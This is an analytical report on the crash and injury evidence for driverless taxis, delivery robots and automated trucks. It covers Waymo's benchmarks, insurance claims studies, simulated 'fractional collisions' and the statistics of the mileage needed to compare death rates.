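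Waymo's advantage also varies by city, from 65% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco, mostly because the human crash rate varies. Human drivers' rate ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's ranges only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. A company that applied San Francisco's 90% to Phoenix would therefore expect a larger benefit than Waymo has achieved there.

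The overall reduction in injury crashes has changed little as the fleet has grown. The first study of this kind found 80% fewer at 7.1 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer at 220 million. The two totals overlap, so the second result does not independently confirm the first. But Waymo drove more than a third of its miles in the first half of 2026, so if safety had seriously worsened in that period, the overall figure would have begun to show it.

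### The crashes Waymo avoids

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), by six Waymo researchers, sorts crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, into eleven types. The biggest difference was at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles than human drivers (95% interval 87% to 99%). Waymo also had clearly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and clearly fewer that involved no other vehicle. The study found no crash type in which Waymo was clearly worse than human drivers, but it does not list rear-end crashes among the types with a clear reduction in injury crashes.

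The later data have the same pattern, with enough crashes to measure the rear-end reduction.

| Type of injury crash, to June 2026 | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 12 | 68 | 82% |
| Secondary (after an earlier collision) | 23 | 55 | 59% |
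| Front to rear | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Almost half of the 841 injury crashes that driverless cars avoided would have happened at intersections. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of the injury crashes driverless cars still have, compared with a sixth of those human drivers have.

Waymo's figures don't show how often its cars were the striking vehicle in a rear-end crash and how often they were the struck one. In Jang's data, driverless vehicles were the striking vehicle in about 12 rear-end crashes for every 100 in which they were struck. If Waymo's 88 crashes split the same way, its cars hit another vehicle in about 10 and were hit in about 78. For human drivers, the 169 crashes would split evenly, about 85 each way. On this estimate, Waymo's cars rarely hit the vehicle in front, but other drivers hit them from behind nearly as often as they hit one another.

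A car has limited control over whether the driver behind hits it, although braking harshly would increase the risk. Jang found no sign of harsh braking in how the vehicles were moving. Driverless vehicles were stationary at impact in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. In same-direction sideswipes, however, driverless vehicles were stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. Some of those driverless vehicles may have stopped to avoid the crash, and others may have stopped somewhere awkward, but the crash files don't separate the two.

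### What insurers paid for

A liability claim is a demand that a driver's insurer pay for harm the driver caused to someone else. If a truck runs into the back of a stationary Waymo and anyone is hurt, the crash enters Waymo's injury statistics, but the truck's insurer normally pays. Claims therefore mainly reflect crashes that the insured driver caused. They are also recorded separately from company crash reports, so researchers who use them don't have to decide which company-reported crashes a person would have reported to the police.

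Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), worked with Waymo on two studies of such claims. In the first, which covered 3.8 million driverless miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. It found nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims, according to Jang's 2026 paper on pricing insurance for automated vehicles, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*.

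The researchers matched the figure for human drivers to Waymo's driving by zip code. This is coarser than Waymo's matching by district, because insurers generally know where a car's owner lives but not where the car goes. If a suburban commuter hits someone downtown, the claim counts toward the suburb.

Waymo's cars are newer than the average human-driven car. Newer cars are more likely to have automatic braking, so part of Waymo's advantage could come from equipment that people can buy today. The second study therefore added a benchmark based on human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021. The expected numbers in the table are calculated from the published reductions.

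| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | Expected, all cars | Reduction | Expected, newer cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | About 75 | 88% | About 64 | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | About 25 | 92% | About 20 | 90% |

People driving the newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. This difference, some of which may come from who buys newer cars, explains very little of Waymo's advantage. Waymo's injury result rests on only two claims, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction compared with the newer cars could be anywhere from about 64% to 99%. Injury claims can also arrive long after a crash, so a recent count may be too low.

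The 92% reduction in injury claims is larger than the 82% reduction in injury crashes, and rear-end crashes may explain most of the gap. Removing the crashes in which someone hit the car from behind leaves about 105 for Waymo and 939 for human drivers, a reduction of 89%. The two studies cover different years, so their results are only roughly comparable. The claims figure is more useful to an insurer setting a premium, but the crash figure is more useful to a city that wants to know how many people will be hurt, because it includes people injured when their car is hit from behind.

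### Other operators

Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) is the best public evidence of how much operators can differ. It compared crash rates in San Francisco during the early years of driverless service, when mileage for both Waymo and Cruise was available from the state regulator.

| Driving in San Francisco | Crashes per million miles |
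|---|---|
| Uber drivers | 15.5 |
| Automated cars with a safety driver | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless pilot | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless pilot | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless commercial service | 63.9 |

These are crashes of every severity, including very minor ones, which is why Waymo's rate looks so similar to that of Uber drivers. Human ride-hail datasets that Cruise published gave rates of 36.2 and 50.5, so the human rate also depended on who collected the data. But both driverless companies had to report under the same rules in the same city, and Cruise's rate was about four times Waymo's.

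The mileages were small, about one million for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise, so the crash rates are based on only about 14 and 45 crashes. Cruise's true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 2 to 8 times Waymo's, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Cruise did much of its early driving at night, when human drivers also crash more, and that may explain some of the difference.

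More recent comparisons lack mileage data. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 50 crashes involving Cruise's vehicles from 2021 to 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police, and 10 involving vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Both counts include supervised driving. Zoox's safety record can't be judged from its 10 crashes without knowing how far its vehicles drove. Tesla's robotaxis are even harder to assess. The service opened in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, so its early miles belong with supervised driving, and unlike Waymo, Tesla doesn't publish its driverless mileage. The US reporting order doesn't cover the fleets that Baidu and other Chinese operators run in China.

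Some driving behaviors may be common to all these systems. When Jang left Waymo out of the rear-end analysis, the remaining driverless vehicles still rear-ended others only about 14 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. The interval runs from 0 to 45, so they seem to be better than people at avoiding rear-ending others, but by an uncertain amount. This ratio doesn't measure how often they crash in other ways.

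Even a single company's record does not carry over neatly from one city to the next. Insurers deal with this through a credibility weight, the share of an estimate that comes from a city's own record:

estimated rate = weight × the city's own rate + (1 − weight) × the average rate of all the cities

If a city's own rate is 4 crashes per million miles, the average across cities is 6 and the weight on the city's own rate is 0.46, the estimate is about 5.1. In the insurance paper, Jang applied a more elaborate version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities, and the weights came out between 0.12 and 0.46. No city had enough crashes for its own record to supply half of its estimate. Using data from the other cities predicted crashes better than treating each city alone, so the method could help estimate risk in the next city where Waymo launches. Jang also tried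 giving more weight to data from similar cities, but estimated that it would take about twelve cities to show whether this helps.

Jang treats each new software release as a change in the risk itself, since Waymo's system changed between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Moving to another company changes the software, the sensors, the maps and the people who decide when a vehicle is ready. A new operator has no record, so its weight is zero, and the formula would assign it the average of the companies that publish data, which at present means Waymo. If the new operator were as different from Waymo as Cruise was, the estimate would be too low by a factor of about four.

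### Company authorship

Waymo produced most of this evidence. It runs the comparison that covers driving up to June 2026, its staff wrote the study of 56.7 million miles, and it helped with the insurance research. Three of the six people who wrote the first Swiss Re paper also co-wrote Waymo's crash studies. Swiss Re has an interest in a growing market for insuring automated vehicles, but a reinsurer loses money if it underestimates crash risk, so its incentives are more mixed than Waymo's.

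Several of the studies have passed peer review. Reviewers can catch a mismatched benchmark, but they don't normally audit a company's mileage. The downloadable data are a better safeguard. Waymo (2025) lists four files: its miles in each city, its crashes with their federal report numbers, its comparisons with the benchmarks, and the miles and human crashes in each small area. An outsider can look up every crash in the federal files, redo the adjustment for location and choose a different benchmark. When federal reporting rules loosened in June 2025, the company published notes on how it handled the change. Injuries and airbag deployments must still be reported, so the change had little bearing on the main results.

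Outsiders can't check the mileage or see the video and sensor records that staff use to write the crash reports. A modest error in the mileage would make little difference, because Waymo's injury rate would equal the human one only if its cars had driven about 49 million miles instead of 271 million. Unreported injury crashes are a more serious worry in principle, but the other people in a crash can go to the police, a lawyer or a newspaper, and federal regulators can penalise a company for leaving crashes out.

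Independent studies broadly agree with Waymo's results. The IIHS researchers found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's figure, although they chose their own method and used an earlier period. Their analysis was independent, but their data was only partly so because they relied on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. Jang's findings on the mix of driverless crashes are also consistent with Waymo's large reductions in single-vehicle and intersection crashes.

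An outside study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), reviewed by Jang, seems to conflict with these findings. It compared 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. Crashes were less likely for the first group in most conditions, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning. Because the data mix driverless cars with driver-assisted ones, the result can't be attributed to driverless systems. It is still a good reason to check crash rates at dawn and dusk separately, which Waymo's annual human mileage data do not allow.

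### Criticism and replies

Quartz (2026) reports three criticisms of Waymo's figures: the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, severe crashes are still few, and too much of the evidence comes from Waymo. The restriction to mapped urban roads limits where the result applies, but it doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the human benchmark comes from the same areas. None of the five cities has much snow, so a 95% reduction there is not evidence of how the cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter. Waymo replies to the second criticism that a small fleet can produce a statistically clear result if the difference is large. Three severe crashes against an expected 58 is more than enough to show a reduction, though its size remains uncertain. Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because its cars have driven too few miles.

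Another objection is that many Waymo cars have nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo answers that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed fell by 82%, as did injury crashes, so empty cars cannot explain most of the benefit.

Some critics object that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that nobody has local mileage for sober drivers alone. Goodall's model driver, whose crash rate is one-third below average, allows a rough check. If the same reduction held for injury crashes, which is uncertain, Waymo's cars would still have about 73% fewer of them than the model driver.

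The hardest criticism to answer concerns harm that involves no collision. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), an unofficial copy of a Verge article, describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March. Such delays rarely appear in the federal crash data. Waymo correctly replies that a crash counts if someone hits its car while it is stopped in the road, but this doesn't cover a patient who waits longer for treatment. Waymo also leaves out crashes that its car may have helped to cause without touching anyone, because police data omit the equivalent crashes for human drivers. The federal files include such crashes when someone alleges that the car contributed, so researchers could count them separately. To compare how often driverless cars and human drivers block ambulances, they would need records from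 fire and ambulance services and an equivalent figure for human drivers.

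## What is known about automated delivery vehicles and trucks

Most companies that automate delivery publish much less about their driving than Waymo does. Some report their miles, some report their crashes, and several say only that their vehicles have caused no crashes. The figures below are not enough to calculate a reliable crash rate for any type of automated delivery vehicle, though some fleets are closer to having one than others.

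### Small road vehicles

Nuro was the first company to receive many of the permissions that driverless delivery requires. In 2020 NHTSA exempted its occupantless vehicle from equipment rules written for human drivers, such as the mirror requirement, and California gave it the state's first permit to deploy automated vehicles. Nuro advertises its autonomous miles "without an at-fault incident", which does not rule out crashes in which it was not at fault.

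Waymo's figures include every crash its cars are in, whoever caused it. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Dallas crash in which an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw them across the centre line into the side of an empty Waymo car. The pedestrian died. That death would count under Waymo's rule but not under Nuro's. Counting only at-fault crashes is a reasonable way to look for a driving system's mistakes, but the human rate would then have to exclude the same kinds of crash, and police records often don't settle who was at fault.

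The federal crash files don't provide a rate either, since companies don't have to report their mileage. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies can also ask the agency to withhold the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the vehicle was within its operating conditions. Jang counted 121 incidents from 2021 to 2024 in which a vehicle from a company other than Waymo had no human driver on board. Most were probably Cruise's, which would leave few for the US delivery companies. Without their mileage, a low count isn't evidence that their vehicles are safe.

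Nuro's future miles may add little evidence about the risk of automated delivery. The company began offering its driving system to other firms in 2024, and in 2025 it agreed to supply the system for Uber robotaxis built by Lucid. Miles in those cars will be good evidence about the software in a full-sized passenger car, but weaker evidence about a delivery vehicle half as wide that stops outside people's houses.

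Chinese fleets have driven much further. Neolix claims about 160 million miles, well over half of Waymo's driverless total. At the injury crash rate of Waymo's cars, Neolix's vans would have had about 108 injury crashes by now, enough to calculate a fairly precise rate. That calculation requires the actual number of injury crashes, the rule for which crashes count, and the share of miles that remote operators steered. Comparing the result with human drivers requires a human rate for the same streets. An American rate would be a poor substitute because Chinese cities have far more electric scooters than Phoenix does.

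Neolix's total also averages only about 5,300 miles for each of its 30,000 vans, so many of the vans must be fairly new. Zelos has a licence in Singapore and a trial in Malaysia, where regulators could require full reporting, but a few vans on a 22-kilometre route will take a long time to drive a useful number of miles.

### Box trucks

Gatik runs driverless box trucks between warehouses and shops. In *Driverless trucks can save lives on America's roads*, the Bloomberg columnist Black (2026) describes an 8-mile ride between two shops in Texas with nobody behind the wheel, and says that Gatik's trucks had not been in any traffic accidents. This claim is stronger than Nuro's because it also covers crashes that other drivers cause.

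How impressive a crash-free record is for automated trucks depends on the mileage. Police in the United States record roughly half a million large trucks in crashes each year, or about 1.5 per million truck miles. At that rate, human drivers would average 15 crashes in 10 million miles, so a crash-free record over that distance would be remarkable. They would average only 0.015 crashes in 10,000 miles, so a crash-free record over that distance would mean nothing.

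Gatik's routes also limit how far its record applies. When a truck repeats the same trip between two shops, engineers can study every junction on the way, which is a good way to run a safe service. But the record doesn't cover a truck that serves, for example, forty shops.

### Heavy trucks

Aurora comes closest to having a usable record. Aurora (2026) reported 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026, and *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) puts the total at 440,000 by June. In its second-quarter results, Aurora said its trucks had "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions" over those hundreds of thousands of miles. An observer was in the cab for some of them.

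Other vehicles have hit Aurora's trucks. Aurora's *Detecting and responding to a sideswipe* describes a vehicle that veered into the left side of a trailer at over 65 mph on the route between Fort Worth and El Paso. The system detected the vehicle's movement before the impact and planned to move onto the shoulder, and the operator aboard took control afterward. Aurora presents the case as a success for its system, and it may well have been. But the human truck rate of 1.6 deaths per 100 million miles includes deaths in crashes where another vehicle hits the truck, so Aurora's rate would have to include them too for the two to be comparable.

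Black's column makes it possible to estimate how often human truckers would achieve the same clean record. Black analysed federal data on trucks over 19,500 pounds, which leaves out the heavy pickups that NHTSA's "large trucks" include. About 4,100 people died in crashes involving these trucks in 2024, and the truck driver was probably responsible for about 800 of those deaths, or a fifth. If truckers were also responsible for a fifth of their less serious crashes, the sum for Aurora's distance would be:

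0.44 million miles × 1.5 crashes per million × 0.2 ≈ 0.13

Ordinary drivers would therefore have about a seven in eight chance of driving 440,000 miles without causing a police-reported crash. Aurora's claim is a little stronger than this suggests because it also covers collisions too minor for a police report, but a little weaker because truckers crash less per mile on interstates. Either way, we would expect this record from an average trucker as well as from a good automated system.

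Driverless trucks would save fewer lives than the industry hopes if they only avoided causing crashes. Eliminating every fatal crash that truck drivers now cause would still leave four-fifths of the deaths in truck crashes. Black argues that a truck with sensors on all sides could also avoid some of the crashes that other drivers cause, by noticing bad driving sooner and reacting faster. This is plausible, but it is the part of the case for driverless trucks that most needs evidence, and counting collisions by who caused them can't provide it.

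Aurora's rivals have published less data relevant to crash rates. Bot Auto completed a 230-mile delivery in Texas with no driver, observer or remote operator, according to a machine-written summary, OECD's *Bot Auto Completes First Fully Humanless Commercial Truck Delivery in Texas* (2026). Much of Kodiak's driving for Atlas is on private oilfield roads with little ordinary traffic. PlusAI, which plans to launch in 2027, publishes measures of readiness. Walford reports that in the first half of 2026 its safety case was 93.4% ready, its system drove 99.8% of the miles, and 85.2% of trips needed no remote help. At 99.8%, a person would still drive one mile of a 500-mile run, possibly the hardest one. These figures track the company's progress but don't measure crash rates.

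Federal crash reports include automated trucks. FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes* lists the main truck makers and developers such as Kodiak, Plus and TuSimple among the companies that received the 2021 federal reporting order. In April 2022, a TuSimple truck with a safety driver aboard swerved across an Arizona interstate into a concrete barrier after its system acted on an out-of-date command. Researchers could count such crashes for every truck developer, but they would also need each company's mileage to calculate crash rates. An absence of reports has become harder to interpret since June 2025, when companies no longer had to file every month regardless of whether they had crashes. A company that files nothing may have operated its trucks without a reportable crash, or may not have operated them at all.

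### Pavement robots

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot rolled onto a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A city bus driver braked hard but hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports "up to nine" injuries, based on the bus operator's account. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, changes this maximum to a minimum, "at least nine". The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, classes the injuries as minor in its case file *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.

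The robot belonged to Starship Technologies and was delivering for Bolt. Starship said that the robot had misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and how the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. The company rerouted its robots while it investigated. The bus operator and Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, say that the robot left before the police arrived, but Starship says its data show that the robot moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes.

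Pavement robots are light and slow, so they should rarely do much harm to anyone they hit. But the bus passengers were injured by the braking, not by the robot, so a count of people struck by robots would have missed all of them. The cause is also a worry for a large fleet, because every robot with the same software may misread the signal whenever the advertisement is lit, whereas a person who misreads it one evening will probably read it correctly the next. Once the company knows about the problem, it can correct it for every robot at once, which no one can do for human couriers.

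Other reports are too few and too varied to calculate a rate from. Daily Baltic reports that in April 2020 a robot in Tallinn ran into the wheel of a turning bus without hurting anyone. In Arizona, a 73-year-old woman is suing Starship, alleging that one of its robots knocked her down and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. No court has yet established that this happened. Cases like hers may never appear in crash statistics, since police normally record a traffic crash only if it involves a motor vehicle.

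An injury rate for pavement robots would require a count of everyone hurt in incidents with them, including people in other vehicles, and a measure of how much the robots travel. Road crossings may be a better measure than miles, because a robot that stays on the pavement can trip a pedestrian but is unlikely to make a bus brake, and each crossing adds a chance of that happening. A company could report injuries per million crossings alongside injuries per million miles. The robots should be compared with the couriers they replace, who may walk, cycle or drive, but there is no good injury rate for those couriers either.

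### Estimating risk from simulated crashes

Developers can't wait for enough crashes to compare every new version of their software, so they also estimate how many crashes each version would have had. One method is to simulate what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) combined these simulated collisions with real ones from 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators aboard. This data was enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of minor collisions, but severe collisions are much rarer, so similar differences in their rate would take more miles to detect.

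Nuro researchers have developed a method that counts a simulated collision as a fraction of a collision, described in Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues' *Fractional Collisions* (2025). They run a new version of the software on sensor recordings from test drives. The simulated vehicle may brake or turn where the real one didn't, but the other road users still follow their recorded paths. A driver who would have slowed down in real life may therefore hit the simulated vehicle. Counting every such overlap as a crash would make the software look much too dangerous, so the researchers estimate what the other driver would have done.

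They first detect the conflict and sort it into one of 32 types, such as a cut-in or a vehicle pulling out. They then identify the initiator, which did something surprising, and the responder, which had to react. These labels do not assign blame, so a vehicle that brakes for no reason is the initiator even if the driver behind was following too closely.

Next, the researchers find the point of reaction, the earliest moment at which the responder could have noticed the problem. From there they simulate many plausible reactions, varying how hard the driver brakes and how soon, such as after half a second or after two seconds. They base the probability of each reaction on research into human reactions and on Nuro's own recordings, assuming the responder is sober and watching the road. They model inattentive drivers separately.

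Each simulated reaction ends in a collision or a miss. For a collision between vehicles, a model estimates the change in each vehicle's speed. A change below 6 mph counts as property damage, one from 6 to 20 mph as injury, and one above 20 mph as more severe injury. For pedestrians and cyclists, the classes depend on the speed of contact, with limits at 5 and 15 mph. The lowest class can understate harm to pedestrians, because an elderly person can break a hip after a push at 4 mph.

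The last step is to add up the probabilities:

fractional collisions = sum over all conflicts of the probability that the conflict ends in a collision

In one example, a cyclist crosses in front of a car. The car has an injury-causing collision in 20% of the simulated reactions, has a minor collision in 30%, and stops in time in 50%. The conflict therefore adds 0.2 injury-causing collisions and 0.3 minor ones to the total. Ten such conflicts would add five collisions, even if none had happened on the road.

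Nuro applied this method to 250,000 miles of recordings. Its software started six conflicts with other vehicles that had some chance of ending in a collision. Together, they added up to an expected 0.4 collisions that caused injury and 1.7 that caused only damage. In one conflict, the software turned right into a gap that had opened because traffic was waiting for a school bus, then stopped for no reason. According to the model, there was an 8.5% chance that the driver behind would hit it hard enough to injure someone.

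A figure of 0.4 injury-causing collisions in 250,000 miles is equivalent to 1.6 per million miles, but this rate can't be compared directly with the rate for human drivers. It leaves out conflicts that other road users start, and the method tends to exaggerate the risk because the recorded drivers sometimes speed up when they would really have slowed down. The researchers accept this exaggeration because they are looking for faults to fix. Delivery companies especially need accurate estimates for cyclists, but the model seemed to overestimate injuries in six simulated conflicts with them because it didn't allow the cyclist to swerve slightly.

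### How well the estimates matched real crashes

Roy-Singh and colleagues checked the method against real crashes and near-crashes involving human drivers, taken from dashboard cameras and from the naturalistic driving study that Goodall used for his model driver. If the method works, the crash probabilities for all the scenes should add up to about the number of crashes that happened.

| Severity | Driving study, actual | Driving study, predicted | Dashcam, actual | Dashcam, predicted |
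|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe injury class | 0 | 2.1 | 11 | 8.8 |
| Other injury-causing | 10 | 11.9 | 61 | 33.9 |
| Property damage | 7 | 3.2 | 59 | 36.1 |
| All collisions | 17 | 17.2 | 131 | 78.7 |

In the driving study, the predicted total number of collisions is within 1% of the actual total. A model in which nobody reacted predicted 34 collisions, so simulating human reactions clearly helps. But the close match includes errors that cancel out. The method predicted 14 injury-causing collisions when there were 10, and it predicted fewer than half of the minor ones.

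The match also depends on which scenes the researchers picked. They used 17 crashes and 65 near-crashes, whereas the database had about 15 near-crashes for every crash. The 17 crash scenes contributed 12.6 predicted collisions and the 65 near-crashes 4.6, or 0.07 each. With near-crashes in their true proportion, there would be about 255 of them:

12.6 + 255 × 0.07 ≈ 30

That is nearly 80% too many. The true error may be smaller, since the selected near-crashes may have come closer to being crashes than the rest. Still, the 1% figure is a poor guide to the method's accuracy on a random stretch of road.

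The dashcam prediction was 40% too low. The researchers had 131 crashes and only 37 near-crashes, so their collection contained many drivers who reacted late or not at all. The model replaces these drivers with typical attentive ones, who would have avoided many of the crashes. The researchers give much the same explanation, and it is probably right, but it means the dashcam scenes can't confirm the method either.

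Nuro then put its own software in the responder's place in 205 of these scenes. The software had 26 collisions, while the actual responders had 103. Because the scenes include so many crashes, a better comparison is the 68 collisions that the model predicted for typical drivers. The 62% reduction from that figure is promising, but it applies only to emergencies that people had already got into. A delivery company also needs to know how often its software creates new ones.

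Outside researchers could test the method more directly by predicting a fleet's crashes for the next few million miles and then counting them. Until someone does, fractional collisions are most useful for comparing one version of a company's software with the next, since many of the errors will affect both versions in the same way.

### What carries over from driverless taxis

Waymo's taxi safety record applies best to deliveries made in Waymo's own cars. DoorDash began using these cars for deliveries in Phoenix in 2025, with the same software and on many of the same streets as the taxi rides. The cars carry no passengers and make different stops, but a city could reasonably expect a similar crash rate.

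Safety results for one developer's vehicles do not necessarily apply to another's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* found that in San Francisco, Cruise had a higher crash rate than both Waymo and human drivers. Tesla's Austin robotaxis had been in 14 reported incidents by January 2026, some of which involved reversing into fixed objects, according to Auto Connected Car News' *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2026). In 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into the driving system of Avride, a company that makes pavement robots as well as robotaxis.

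Delivery driving would differ from taxi driving even if the vehicle used Waymo's software. The table shows which differences should raise or lower the vehicle's crash or injury rate relative to a taxi's.

| | Parcel vans and small occupantless vehicles | Heavy trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Similar city streets | Better: interstates have fewer crashes per mile, but Waymo's results don't cover them |
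| Speed | Better on slow streets, worse if the vehicle can't keep up with traffic | Worse: crashes are more severe |
| Stopping and parking | Worse: many more stops, often beside parked cars | Few stops on the road, but difficult manoeuvres in yards |
| Loads | Little difference for parcels | Worse: braking changes with the load |
| Hours | Better: mostly daytime | Worse where trucks run all night |
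| Shape | Better if narrow and empty | Worse: long, with a trailer that cuts corners |

A driverless truck with the same skills as a Waymo car could still show a much smaller advantage over human drivers on interstates. Nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoid would have happened at intersections, which interstates do not have.

For parcel vans, the main problem is how often they stop. A taxi that makes two stops in a five-mile ride stops 0.4 times per mile, while a van that makes 150 stops on a 60-mile round stops 2.5 times per mile, about six times as often. Of the 183 injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, 12 were with vehicles alongside them. If all 12 were connected with stopping, and such crashes became six times as common, the total would rise by a third, to 243. A human-driven van makes the same stops and would also have more crashes, so the rate ratio could move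 in either direction.

Parcel vans also reverse more than taxis do, and the evidence on reversing is poor. In Jang's data, reversing accounted for about ten times as large a share of the more serious crashes for automated vehicles as for human-driven ones, but each of the automated vehicles' reversing crashes counted as serious only because the automated vehicle was towed. When Jang counted tows of the other vehicle instead, no reversing crashes remained. Jang also removed 222 reports from parking lots, as most researchers would, because the human data cover public roads. Delivery vehicles do much of their reversing in such places, so a taxi company could have a serious problem there without its published crash rate showing it.

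Working by day should lower an automated van's crash rate, but the van's advantage over human drivers may be smaller than an automated taxi's late at night, because few people drive drunk by day. If half of the taxi's advantage came from not being drunk or asleep, a daytime delivery fleet with the same software would lack most of that half.

Empty vehicles should injure fewer people. In the more serious driverless crashes that Jang studied, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty automated vehicle and 44% of those with an occupied one. Part of the gap may arise because taxis looking for their next passenger use quieter or slower roads. Hubbard reports that Waymo's vehicles already drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, so Waymo's injury rate includes some of the benefit that a delivery fleet with no one on board would get in full.

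Load makes the biggest difference for trucks. A fully loaded tractor-trailer at 65 mph needs more than 500 feet to stop, compared with about 300 for a car, and an empty one handles differently. Taxis rarely run into the vehicle ahead, but a truck would have to detect hazards much earlier to match that record. Trucks also have more parts that can fail. Black counted about 50 fatal crashes in 2024 that probably began with a mechanical fault in the truck, a small share of the total. A human driver may hear a tyre failing or feel the trailer pull to one side, but a driverless truck needs a sensor to detect each of these problems. Gatik has arranged for Goodyear to monitor its trucks' tyres.

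## How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are so rare per mile that they are the hardest to compare. At the 2024 US rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, one person dies for every 84 million miles. A parcel van that covers 18,000 miles a year would need more than 4,600 years to drive that far. A small automated fleet with no deaths may be very safe, or it may not have driven far enough for a death to be likely with any driver.

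### The rule of three

The usual tool is the Poisson model, which describes events that happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the expected number of fatal crashes over some distance is m, the probability of having exactly k of them is:

e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

For no crashes at all, this reduces to e^(−m). A fleet with one expected fatal crash has a 37% chance of having none, and a fleet with three expected has a 5% chance. This is the origin of the "rule of three": after n miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. A fleet with a higher rate would have had at least one death more than 95% of the time. To show a rate below the national one, a fleet therefore needs:

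3 ÷ 1.19 per 100 million miles ≈ 252 million miles without a death

A single death on the way raises the requirement to about 400 million miles. (The model fits fatal crashes slightly better than deaths, since one crash can kill several people.)

The required mileage also depends on which human drivers are the baseline. Koopman estimates that unimpaired drivers go about 200 million miles between deaths, according to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024). Showing that automated vehicles have a lower death rate than these drivers would take 600 million death-free miles. The requirement also varies by road type. Scanlon and colleagues give 2023 rates of 1.60 deaths per 100 million miles on surface streets and 0.59 on freeways, so it is about 190 million miles on surface streets and 510 million on freeways.

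The IIHS study provides a second example. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 involvements of human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. Waymo's cars had none in about 50 million driverless miles:

50 million miles × 2.2 per 100 million = 1.1 expected

e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.33

Human drivers would have had a one in three chance of covering the same distance without a death, and even a fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers would have had an 11% chance. The clean record therefore proves little about the automated fleet's safety.

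The two examples use different units. A two-car crash that kills one person counts once in the national rate and twice in the IIHS rate, which also excludes freeways. A company that counts its own vehicles' fatal crashes on city streets should use the IIHS rate of 2.2. With that benchmark, it would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Using the national rate of 1.19 instead would nearly double the distance.

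Signs that a system may be dangerous can appear after far fewer miles than it takes to show that it is safe. At 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, human drivers would have only about a 4% chance of a fatal crash in their first 2 million miles. If a delivery company has one that early, its regulator has reason to look closely. But the crash doesn't prove that the system is dangerous, because if ten fleets each drove 2 million miles as safely as people do, there would be about a 36% chance that at least one of them had a fatal crash.

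### RAND's billions of miles

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, brought this reasoning to prominence in the debate over automated cars. It calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to meet three tests, using the US rates for 2013.

| Test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
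| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row applies the rule of three to a slightly lower death rate. The other two rows require many more miles because the fleet must have enough deaths to measure its death rate. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. Over the 11 billion miles in the last row, the automated fleet would have about 99 deaths and human drivers about 124. If the fleet were only 5% safer, the test would require 215 billion miles.

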